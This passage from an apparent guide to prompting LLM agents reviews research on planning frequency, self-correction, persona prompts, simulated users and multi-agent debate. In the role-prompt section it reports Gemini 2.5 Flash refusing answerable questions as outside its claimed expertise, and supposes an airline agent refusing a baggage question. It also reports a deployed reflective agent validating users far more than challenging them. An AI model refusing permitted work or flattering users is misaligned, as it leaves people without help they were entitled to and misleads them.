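where E is the average over the plans the model might write. The agent can't calculate these quantities exactly, but the inequality shows what matters. The left side grows as the old plan goes out of date, a process they call plan drift. Detailed plans go out of date sooner than general ones, and all plans do so faster when the environment changes unpredictably. Instability means that the agent keeps changing course before any plan has had time to work.

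They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with different planning intervals and ran each version 100 times.

| Planning interval | Average score | Generated tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used 69 times as many generated tokens as never planning and scored almost the same. Planning every four steps scored highest, 0.036 above never planning, but used about 21 times as many tokens. In a second game, where the agent searched for a route through a partly hidden network, planning at every step led to the most backtracking.

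The best interval depends on the model and the task, so four steps is not a general recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network game the more often it planned, perhaps because the game was easy enough for it without a plan. In Crafter, some of its loss from constant planning came from a formatting problem, since it confused the tag for plans with the tags it uses for its own reasoning.

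Paglieri and colleagues instructed models to plan only when necessary, but the models tended to plan either always or never. So they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, first on examples of both planning and acting without a plan, and then with reinforcement learning. It scored 0.387 with 1,714 tokens per game, while a version trained in the same way without plans scored 0.298. The trained agent never completed the game on its own, but it did with plans written by a person, so the quality of its own plans was apparently one of the limits on its performance.

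### Choosing a planning procedure

A developer should first run the agent without a separate plan. If it usually finishes in a few actions, or if it fails because it misreads results rather than because it takes steps in the wrong order, a planner is unlikely to help. A reasoning model may already write its own plan.

1. **Can a program check the plan?** If the rules, the starting situation and the goal are all available in a precise form, a conventional planner or solver may do the whole job. If only the rules are, the model can draft plans for a program to check. For an airline agent, such a program could reject any plan that changes a basic economy ticket.

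2. **How much does the agent know at the start?** If the right steps depend on facts it hasn't looked up, such as the cabin class of a booking, it should look them up before planning. If the important facts will appear only along the way, the first plan should be short and general.

3. **Can the agent undo its actions?** Search over several alternatives makes sense when the agent can return to an earlier state, work on a copy or compare drafts, and when it has a cheap way to score them. Before an action that it can't undo, it should check that the plan still fits the latest results, and for a costly action it should ask a person to confirm.

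4. **How long is the task?** For a short task with predictable steps, one plan at the start is enough. In a longer one, the agent will need to revise its plan. Because prompts to plan "when necessary" proved unreliable, it may work better to have the scaffold request a new plan after a failed tool call, an empty search result or the last step of the old plan. Paglieri and colleagues didn't test such triggers, so a developer should compare them with a fixed interval and with no plan at all, counting the tokens each uses.

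## Asking the model to check its own work

A program can check a plan or an answer only if someone has written down what counts as correct. When nobody has, developers often ask the model to check its own work. This takes at least one more model call. The revision that follows can correct a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, so the value of self-checking depends on how often each happens.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

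*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one model draft an answer, criticise the draft and revise it. The criticism and revision repeat for up to four rounds, with earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. In one example, the model writes a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. It then notes that the loop is slow and that N(N + 1)/2 gives the sum directly, and rewrites the program. This is intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no outside feedback.

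The method helped most on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. GPT-4 sped up 27.3% of slow programs at its first attempt and 36.0% after revision. In conversation, judges preferred its revised reply to the first draft 74.6% of the time. The paper lists this as a gain of 49.2 points, from 25.4 to 74.6, but both figures come from the same comparison, and judges with no preference would have given each version a 50% share.

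On school arithmetic, checking and revising its own answers raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 92.9% to 93.1%. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which revision had failed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. Only 6% failed because the model revised poorly after good feedback.

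In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), the agent instead starts with a result from its environment, such as success, failure or a score. The model writes a lesson based on the result, and the scaffold adds that lesson to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task.

| Step | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Draft an answer | Attempt the task |
| Feedback | The model criticises its draft | **The environment returns a result (external feedback)** |
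| Use of the feedback | The model revises the draft | The model writes a lesson |
| Repetition | Criticise and revise again | Attempt the task again with the lesson in the prompt |

Reflexion raised the success rate on ALFWorld's household games by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. It also added 20 points on HotpotQA's questions and up to 11 on HumanEval's programming problems.

Some of this gain may have come from retrying rather than from the lessons. An agent that learns nothing and has a 10% chance of winning a game on each attempt will win at least once in 12 more attempts 72% of the time. A fair baseline would use the same success signal to decide whether to retry but write no lessons, as Kapoor and colleagues' simple coding agent did.

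*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) tested Reflexion with and without external tools such as search. Averaged over several models, accuracy on HotpotQA was 80.8% for direct answers, 88.0% for Reflexion with tools and 69.5% for Reflexion without them. The loss without tools may not be typical. On competition mathematics, Reflexion without tools scored ten points below direct answering in the paper's main results, but four points above it in a separate cost analysis.

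How much a lesson helps also depends on the model that writes it. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the correct answers to questions the models had got wrong and asked them to write hints that didn't give the answers away. When the models tried those questions again with their own hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

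### Early gains that relied on the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that two earlier papers, including the one on Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without the correct answers. The table below shows accuracy, in percent, after up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each.

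| Model and benchmark | First answer | Answer key decides when to stop | Model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, the model never revises a right answer. On multiple-choice questions, each wrong answer also eliminates an option. Random guessing among the remaining options would correct a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% on CommonSenseQA, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. Guessing would raise GPT-4 to 91.0%, higher than the 85.5% it reached by revising.

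Huang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4-Turbo to criticize its answers, and none raised its accuracy. They also traced one gain to a poor first prompt. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say to use them all. The criticism prompt asked for the missing words. With the original prompts, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the team stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

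The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no earlier work showing that prompted models could correct themselves from their own feedback on general tasks. It found that correction works well with reliable external feedback, that large-scale training can enable it, and that a few tasks are unusually suited to it. These conclusions describe models up to early 2024, but the exception for suitable tasks helps interpret newer results.

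### The break-even repair rate

Let a be the share of first answers that are right. Let h be the share of those right answers that revision makes wrong (the harmful-flip rate), and r the share of wrong answers that it makes right (the repair rate). After revision, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

a′ = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ah. Revision therefore helps only if

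r > ah / (1 − a)

If revision makes 5% of right answers wrong, a model that starts at 80% accuracy must fix more than 20% of its errors to improve overall. A model that starts at 95% must fix more than 95% of them, because it has 19 right answers for every wrong one. If an answer key is used to prevent any right answer from being changed to a wrong one, every fix raises accuracy.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports two cases with the same repair rate and opposite outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its errors on GSM8K and spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% of its errors on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. It spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2% because it had far more right answers to spoil than errors to repair.

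The large gain on GSM8K started from an initial score of 17.4%, but Pushkin and colleagues measured 67.3% for the same Llama-3.1-8B model when they gave it only the question. This gap suggests that the first prompt or the limit on the model's output lowered the initial score, and that revision recovered some of the loss.

The formula also shows what happens when a model revises repeatedly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the accuracy after t rounds. In the notation used here, it is

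aₜ = U − (1 − h − r)ᵗ (U − a₀), with U = r / (r + h)

where a₀ is the initial accuracy and U is the level that accuracy approaches. With h = 0.05 and r = 0.20, U is 0.80. A model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 65% after one round, 68.8% after two and 71.6% after three, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after the first.

Yang and colleagues found that this curve closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds. The curve assumes that h and r stay constant and that the model sees only its latest answer. In practice, r may fall because the easiest errors to repair disappear first.

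Tie and colleagues' tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult question sets give an idea of how much external evidence adds. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to test its draft and answers them itself. This method repaired 40.8% of errors and spoiled 7.5% of right answers, so U is about 84%. In RARR, the scaffold searches for evidence before the model revises. This method repaired 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, so U is about 91%. If these rates stayed the same, a model that already scores 88% would lose accuracy with Chain-of-Verification and gain accuracy with RARR.

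### Two studies from 2026

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revise their own answers without external feedback. Revision raised the score in 31 of 35 combinations of model and test, and 19 of those gains were significant.

Revision produced the largest gains on Boolean satisfiability problems, where it removed an average of 65.66% of the models' initial errors. In one such problem, the model must choose true or false for each of 19 variables so that 40 short conditions all hold. The other tests included BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam.

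Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to calculate h and r. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | h | r | r needed to break even | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6 | 0 | 73.7 | 0 | 93.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended BBEH | 35.3 | 6.8 | 21.8 | 3.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice BBEH | 84.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 18.3 | 85.1 |
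| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice BBEH | 35.0 | 37.9 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0 | 77.3 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 13.5 |

When asked to check its answers, Haiku never changed a right answer to a wrong one on satisfiability problems. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected 51 answers and made 53 right answers wrong, so accuracy fell by only half a point even though 104 of the 400 answers changed between right and wrong. On the expert exam, it changed more than three quarters of its right answers to wrong ones but still scored slightly higher, because few of its first answers were right. That gain was not significant, and it could have come from answering the questions again mostly independently of the first answers.

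In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked five models and a group of crowdworkers to revise their earlier answers to the same tasks. They also had each model answer again without seeing its first answer, and repeated both conditions ten times.

In one task, MalAlgoQA, models chose which of four explanations best fitted a given answer to a mathematics question. For four of the five models, the accuracy of revised and fresh answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's revised answers were significantly less accurate, at 80.9% against 82.9% for its fresh ones. On TISER, a set of questions about the timing of events, the team states that no model gained significantly, but its table shows that Claude did, from 53.0% to 54.8%.

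On the third task, predicting the 1-to-10 rating that accompanied a film review, revision increased the mean squared error of all five models by 8% to 29%. People improved on all three tasks. Their average accuracy on MalAlgoQA rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, and their mean squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, though four of the models had a lower error than that on their first attempt. Tao and colleagues don't report having people answer a second time from scratch, so practice or closer attention may explain some of the improvement.

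### Why the results differ

| | Stav and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Satisfiability, BBEH, expert questions, word games | MalAlgoQA, questions about time, film ratings |
| Models | Five from 2025 and 2026 | Five, mostly from 2024, and two GPT-5 models on MalAlgoQA |
| Revision prompt | Varies by task; on satisfiability, check every condition | Agree or disagree with "another annotator" |
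| Second independent attempt | None | Ten runs per model and task |

The tasks explain much of the difference. Nineteen variables allow 524,288 combinations of true and false, so finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one means reading 40 conditions. A film rating can't be checked this way, because the review doesn't determine which number its writer chose. The studies' results are closer on the types of question that are most similar between them. On multiple-choice BBEH, revision lowered two models' scores slightly and raised the other three by 1 to 6 points.

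Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it is to verify an answer to each of 23 BBEH tasks. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings). But the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles, which were rated below average for ease of verification and highest for the amount of reasoning required. So a second attempt at a long chain of reasoning may help even when the answer is hard to check.

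The difference in models explains less. No model appears in both studies, and Tao and colleagues mostly used older ones. But they also tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 on MalAlgoQA, where revision lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively.

The prompts may explain some of the remaining difference. On BBEH, Stav and colleagues first told the model to give a short answer or a letter, then allowed it to think step by step when revising. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. In the other study, inviting models to disagree with another annotator probably encouraged needless changes. When Tao and colleagues told models to revise film ratings only if they found a specific error, the models revised much less and the harm shrank but did not disappear.

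The gains in the study by Stav and colleagues would be easier to interpret if it had included a second independent attempt as a comparison. A fresh answer to the same prompt is on average no better than the first, so a second attempt could explain Haiku's 18-point gain on satisfiability only if something selected the better of the two. Haiku initially failed 24.4% of the problems. If every problem were equally hard for it, two independent attempts and a perfect check would solve 1 − 0.244², or about 94%. Haiku reached 93.6% by revising. A developer who can write a program to check the conditions might therefore do nearly as well by requesting a fresh answer after each failure, although a second attempt would help less if the problems varied in difficulty.

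Tao and colleagues also argue that a first answer can't add information, because the model derives it from the question alone. Tran and Kiela make the same argument about messages within a team, and both arguments are weak because they assume an ideal reader. In a satisfiability problem, the conditions determine which solutions are right, so no information is missing. The model lacks only computation, and a second call supplies more of it. The results for people support this, since people also improved without new information.

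On multiple-choice questions, Tao and colleagues calculate bits of information from how often the model answers correctly. They acknowledge that the bits are therefore not separate evidence. The evidence against revision is the comparison with fresh answers, which is good evidence for those tasks and prompts.

They also tested finding errors separately from fixing them. On MalAlgoQA, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect some of their errors. The team then told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Random guessing among the other three explanations would fix a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude 37.2%, but GPT-4o only matched guessing, and Llama and Mistral fixed about 17%. Being told that an answer is wrong may not be enough to correct it, so a test is more useful if it also reports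 what failed.

### Deciding whether to revise

A developer can limit how often revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one by asking for a revision only when it seems likely to help, or by always asking and accepting only some of the results. Asking selectively saves computation by skipping unneeded revisions. Always asking lets the developer use evidence from the revised answer, such as whether it passes a test, to decide whether to accept it.

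Zhang studied the first option with 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether models can judge if a set of correlations supports a claim about causes. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Zhang then trained a gate, a small classifier that uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was readable, to determine whether to request a revision.

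| Model and benchmark | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The gate was very useful in the first case, added almost nothing to revision in the second and lost the whole gain in the third. Even when Zhang chose among the three policies separately for each model and benchmark, the chosen policy scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. He calls these results exploratory because he couldn't confirm that every result used separate questions to build and test the gate. They are reason enough to compare any gate with both simple policies, but not yet to prefer a trained gate.

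In a test of five ways to ask a model to check its answer, using 11 models on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least damage, while stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful flips (right answers made wrong) than repairs (wrong answers made right). For arithmetic, Zhang used a stricter prompt that told the model to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete error. With OLMo-3-7B, there were no harmful flips or repairs, and 533 answers were right both before and after the check. A strict rule can prevent repairs as well as harmful flips, and the accuracy score alone wouldn't show whether the model had checked anything.

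### A working procedure

Before adding a revision step, a developer should put every requirement in the first prompt and let the model reason in its first attempt if the task needs it. Otherwise, the developer will credit revision with improvements that come from instructions the first prompt should have included.

The best feedback comes from something that can detect the error independently. For code, that means running tests and returning the error messages. For an airline agent, the program that rejects forbidden changes can also return the rule that each one breaks. The check has to run before the agent acts, since the agent can't undo a cancellation. Reflexion's retries suit tasks that the agent can restart, such as writing a program in a test environment. Criticism from another copy of the model, as in debate, adds no external information if both copies read the same material.

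If no such check exists, the developer can prompt the model to name the requirement its draft breaks and give evidence, and to keep the draft if it can't. The developer should then run the revision step on tasks with known answers and record how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. McNemar's test compares these two counts. The repair rate is hard to measure when accuracy is high, because a model that is right on 180 of 200 tasks leaves only 20 errors to repair. If revision repairs 6 of them, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 50%.

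Some mistakes cost more than others. If spoiling a right answer is λ times as costly as leaving a wrong one, revision is worthwhile only when

r > λah / (1 − a)

before counting the extra calls. With a = 0.80 and h = 0.05, the required repair rate is 20% when both count equally. When a harmful flip costs five times as much, it is 100%, so revision can't be worthwhile.

One round is a sensible limit for intrinsic self-correction. In the Self-Refine experiments, the average score for speeding up programs rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then only to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. Tao and colleagues ran up to five rounds on MalAlgoQA and found almost no gain after the first. Further rounds make more sense when each brings a new test result, but they still need a limit. The scaffold should keep the best version that passed rather than the last one written. A round of criticism and revision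 takes two extra calls, so the developer should also try using those tokens for two more independent answers and a vote.

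## Giving the model a role

A role prompt takes less compute than a round of criticism and revision, since it adds one sentence and no extra model call. Developers use sentences that begin with "You are" to tell the model it is an expert, to state its job, or to have it imitate a kind of person. These three uses work differently, so testing one gives little evidence about the others.

### Expertise, jobs and simulated people

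Telling a model that it is an expert, as in "You are a physicist," makes technical terms and a textbook tone more probable, because physicists often write that way in the training text. Developers hope that it also makes correct physics more probable. However, the line adds no facts and stays the same for every question, so it gives the model no information about which answer is correct. Any gain in accuracy has to come from knowledge that the model already has but doesn't use when given the question alone.

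A job description can give the model information it needs. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) gives two prompts for an assistant at an asset manager in Hong Kong. In the vague one, the assistant helps "with client communications and quarterly reporting". In the specific one, it uses only approved data fields and emails quarterly performance updates to existing clients who are professional investors and have agreed to direct marketing. Only the specific prompt settles whether the agent may email a former client.

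In a simulation, the model might answer as a 60-year-old farmer in Kenya or an impatient customer. The aim is to reproduce the answers such people would give, including their mistakes and disagreements, so a factually correct answer can be a poor simulation.

### Expert personas and accuracy

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, including lawyer, software engineer and mother, on 2,410 MMLU questions with open-weight models from four families. No role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone, and some lowered it. Roles that matched the subject did only about 0.4 percentage points better than roles that didn't.

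Accuracy rose significantly when the team used the answer key to pick the best role for each question. This selection is a form of pass@k with 162 slightly different prompts, so accuracy would rise even if roles affected answers at random. When the team tried to predict the best role from the question, most methods did little better than choosing one at random.

In 2025, Savir Basil, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School tested six models on harder questions in science, engineering and law. Nearly 200 questions came from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The prompts gave the model no role, expertise in the question's field, expertise in another field, or the role of a layperson or small child. According to Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the team collected 25 answers to each question for every model and prompt, or about 12,500 answers per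 model for each prompt.

Expert roles gave no consistent gain, even when the expertise matched the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, but Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, describes any gains as small and model-specific. A toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models. This difference makes sense because a role can lead a model to use less of its knowledge but can't give it more.

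Assigning the model mismatched expertise sometimes lowered accuracy too, and it led Gemini 2.5 Flash to refuse some questions on the grounds that it wasn't qualified. It refused some of them in more than 10 of 25 attempts. If refusals count as wrong, accuracy on such a question is below 60% even if every other answer is correct. An airline agent given the role of "refund specialist" might similarly refuse a baggage question that it could answer.

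In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 4,488 science questions from nine tasks, using five versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). The table shows each version's average accuracy relative to the first, calculated from the rounded differences that Kassis reports.

| System prompt | Difference in points |
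|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0 |
| One sentence naming the matching profession | −0.1 |
| Long profile of the matching profession | −0.6 |
| Long profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 |
| Long general guide to scientific rigour | +0.3 |

The 95% interval for the matching profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, so a large average benefit is unlikely. The profile also made each successful call 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive, while the one-sentence role cost about the same as the baseline.

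In an agent, the long profile did more harm. On 60 bioinformatics problems, each run three times, the agent solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it. The profile is sent again at every step, so one of median length (about 4,800 tokens) adds 192,000 tokens over 40 steps, almost a third of the 600,000 allowed per run. The agent hit the token or time limit in 88 of 180 runs with the profile and 61 of 180 without it.

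The same experiment shows how a persona can seem to improve accuracy when the difference has another cause. On one benchmark, the model answered 71.6% of questions correctly with the profile and 54.0% with the baseline in the first round of calls. Most of the difference came from calls that failed at the provider, which happened more often with the short prompt. An experimenter who counted these failures as wrong answers would have reported a gain of almost 18 points. After retries, the scores were 72.2% with the profile and 71.4% with the baseline.

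Results with open-weight models vary more. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that the shortest expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert roles mostly helped or made no significant difference. The clearest gains came from roles written for each question, such as an expert in the properties of the ceiling function. Another model wrote these roles after reading the question, so they may have worked partly as hints about which concept to use.

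They also found that an irrelevant line, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is for the worst of several names or colours, so it overstates the typical effect. Even so, a change in score after adding a role doesn't by itself show that the expertise caused it.

### What a role can usefully change

Most developers have other reasons to give an agent a role. A role can set the tone and audience of the replies, keep them consistent across thousands of conversations, and mark which requests fall outside the job. It can also set a viewpoint. In Wharton's example, a compliance officer and a sales executive would point out different risks and opportunities. Developers give different roles to the copies of a model in a debate or the members of a team for similar reasons.

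In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and a second model score the answers from one to five. Choosing a suitable expert role for each question raised the score for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over six qualities hardly changed. Roles helped very slightly on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and hurt on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). The answers with these roles were longer, and the second model may have scored length as depth.

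Hu and colleagues found that expert roles lowered MMLU accuracy, but a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests that models refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Unlike a physics-expert role, the safety role gives the model a job that changes what it should do with a request.

Instructions about character can have less effect than their author intends. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a deployed agent that helped people reflect. Its prompt included instructions to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, yet the agent validated users in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in only 1.2%. A developer who wants a critical reviewer should therefore count how often the agent offers criticism.

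### Titles and duties

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a list of duties adds to a job title. Eight recent models acted as the program chair of a scientific conference and decided whether to accept a paper. They could read the paper, its reviews and a recommendation from another agent. In the critical cases, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision and one specific review argued for it.

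Chairs given only a title and a task followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions. Adding duties, such as deciding independently and overriding recommendations that only counted votes, lowered this to 28%. The rate fell from 71% to 33% for GLM-5.3 but only from 20% to 19% for Claude Opus 5. The duties also made models overrule some well-argued majorities. When three specific reviews supported the real decision, agreement with them fell from 99% to 91%. Every version included a title, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of the title itself.

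OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still opens its suggested prompt with a role of one or two sentences. The role is meant to define the model's "function, context, and job" rather than claim an expertise, so this advice is consistent with the accuracy results. An exam question already contains the whole task and leaves little for a role to specify, whereas a customer's message to an airline's agent doesn't include the airline's policy or the limits of the agent's authority. The rest of the suggested prompt covers personality, the goal, success criteria, constraints, the form of the output and when to stop. OpenAI also advises that descriptions of personality shouldn't replace clear goals or rules for using tools.

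### Simulated survey respondents

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to ten questions from a US survey of social attitudes and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The prompt described each respondent by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The models were fairly good at reproducing the overall share of people who chose each answer, especially when they gave a probability for every option instead of picking one.

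The models were much worse at predicting individuals. For comparison, the team built a lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the US survey, and the best model only matched it. On the world survey, the models were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table.

The table needs real answers to the same question, which a company testing a new question doesn't have. The comparison therefore shows that simulation adds little where such answers exist, but not how well it works where they don't. A model that matched the table on US attitudes did much worse than the table on world values, which is a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues also cite an attempt to train models on each country's distribution of answers, which improved predictions for groups but still generalized poorly.

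The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest. A team using the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest attitude would have picked the wrong group in at least half of the cases.

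*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that, for half of the survey questions, the claims that models generated for respondents expressed a single view regardless of demographics. This finding and the seemingly opposite one before it can both be true, because a model may give everyone the same answer to one question, then give all conservatives one answer and all liberals another to the next. In both cases, it leaves out the disagreement within each group.

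### Simulated customers

An agent's score on τ-bench depends partly on how the model playing the customer behaves. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People's messages were short more often than GPT-4o's (29.0% against 1.0%) and polite less often (15.3% against 49.0%). Many simulated customers also gave all the details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

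Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The human participants were also playing assigned customers, so real customers may differ even more from the simulations.

The choice of model to simulate the customer can affect an agent's success rate more than a prompting method does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the same agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. That range is three times the gain from Anthropic's think tool on the same tasks.

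They also had people in four countries try 18 of the tasks. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Some of this error probably comes from how the team grouped the tasks. The hardest group contained tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, but the agent would fail all five about a third of the time on a task with a true success rate of 20%.

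### Rewriting a role prompt and testing it

Here is a prompt for the airline agent that relies on claimed expertise:

> You are a senior ticketing agent with twenty years' experience of fare rules. Help the customer with their request.

This version states the job, the evidence to use and what counts as success:

> You handle booking changes and cancellations for this airline. Your customers may not know fare terms.
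>
> Look up the booking before you decide anything. Base each decision on the booking record and the policy below.
>
> The task is complete when the booking matches what the customer confirmed, every change follows the policy, and your reply gives the price of any change or the rule behind any refusal.
>
> If the policy doesn't settle a request, change nothing and pass the case to a supervisor.

The last paragraph covers cases where the policy had no clear rule, such as upgrading a basic economy ticket to change the flight.

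If the second prompt performs better, the improvement may come entirely from the other paragraphs, which also changed. To test the role, the developer should keep those paragraphs fixed and compare the first one as written with several paraphrases of it, an irrelevant line of similar length, and no line. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used a similar design in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" to show how much scores vary with wording alone. The developer can also restore the twenty years' experience to see whether it improves performance.

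The comparison should measure what the role line is meant to change. If the line is meant to limit scope, the developer can count forbidden changes and unnecessary refusals. If it is meant to set the tone, people can compare replies without knowing which prompt produced them. Testing for accuracy can take many tasks. If two prompts give different outcomes on 10% of tasks and their true accuracy differs by one percentage point, a reliable test needs about 7,800 tasks. If removing the line makes no more difference than paraphrasing it, the developer has no evidence that the role helps and can leave it out.

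## Letting several copies debate an answer

Copies of one model with the same role can give different answers because sampling is random. A vote counts only those answers, not the reasoning behind them. In multi-agent debate, each copy also receives the others' reasoning and can change its answer before the vote. Processing that reasoning uses tokens that could instead go toward sampling more answers, so debate is worth using only if it outperforms a vote over that larger sample.

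### The original procedure and its gains

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave the method its usual form:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. The scaffold shows each agent the others' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated answer.
3. The scaffold repeats this exchange for a set number of rounds.
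4. If the agents still disagree, a majority vote usually settles the answer.

In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems and another counted 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but still got the emeralds wrong and answered 560. After another exchange, it also answered 595.

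Researchers also use "debate" to mean a way of supervising strong models. In this method, a judge weighs competing arguments about answers it may be unable to produce or check alone (Qian, 2026, *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*).

Du and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with three agents and two rounds, on 100 problems per task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Arithmetic expressions | GSM8K |
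|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| One answer, then self-criticism | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 |

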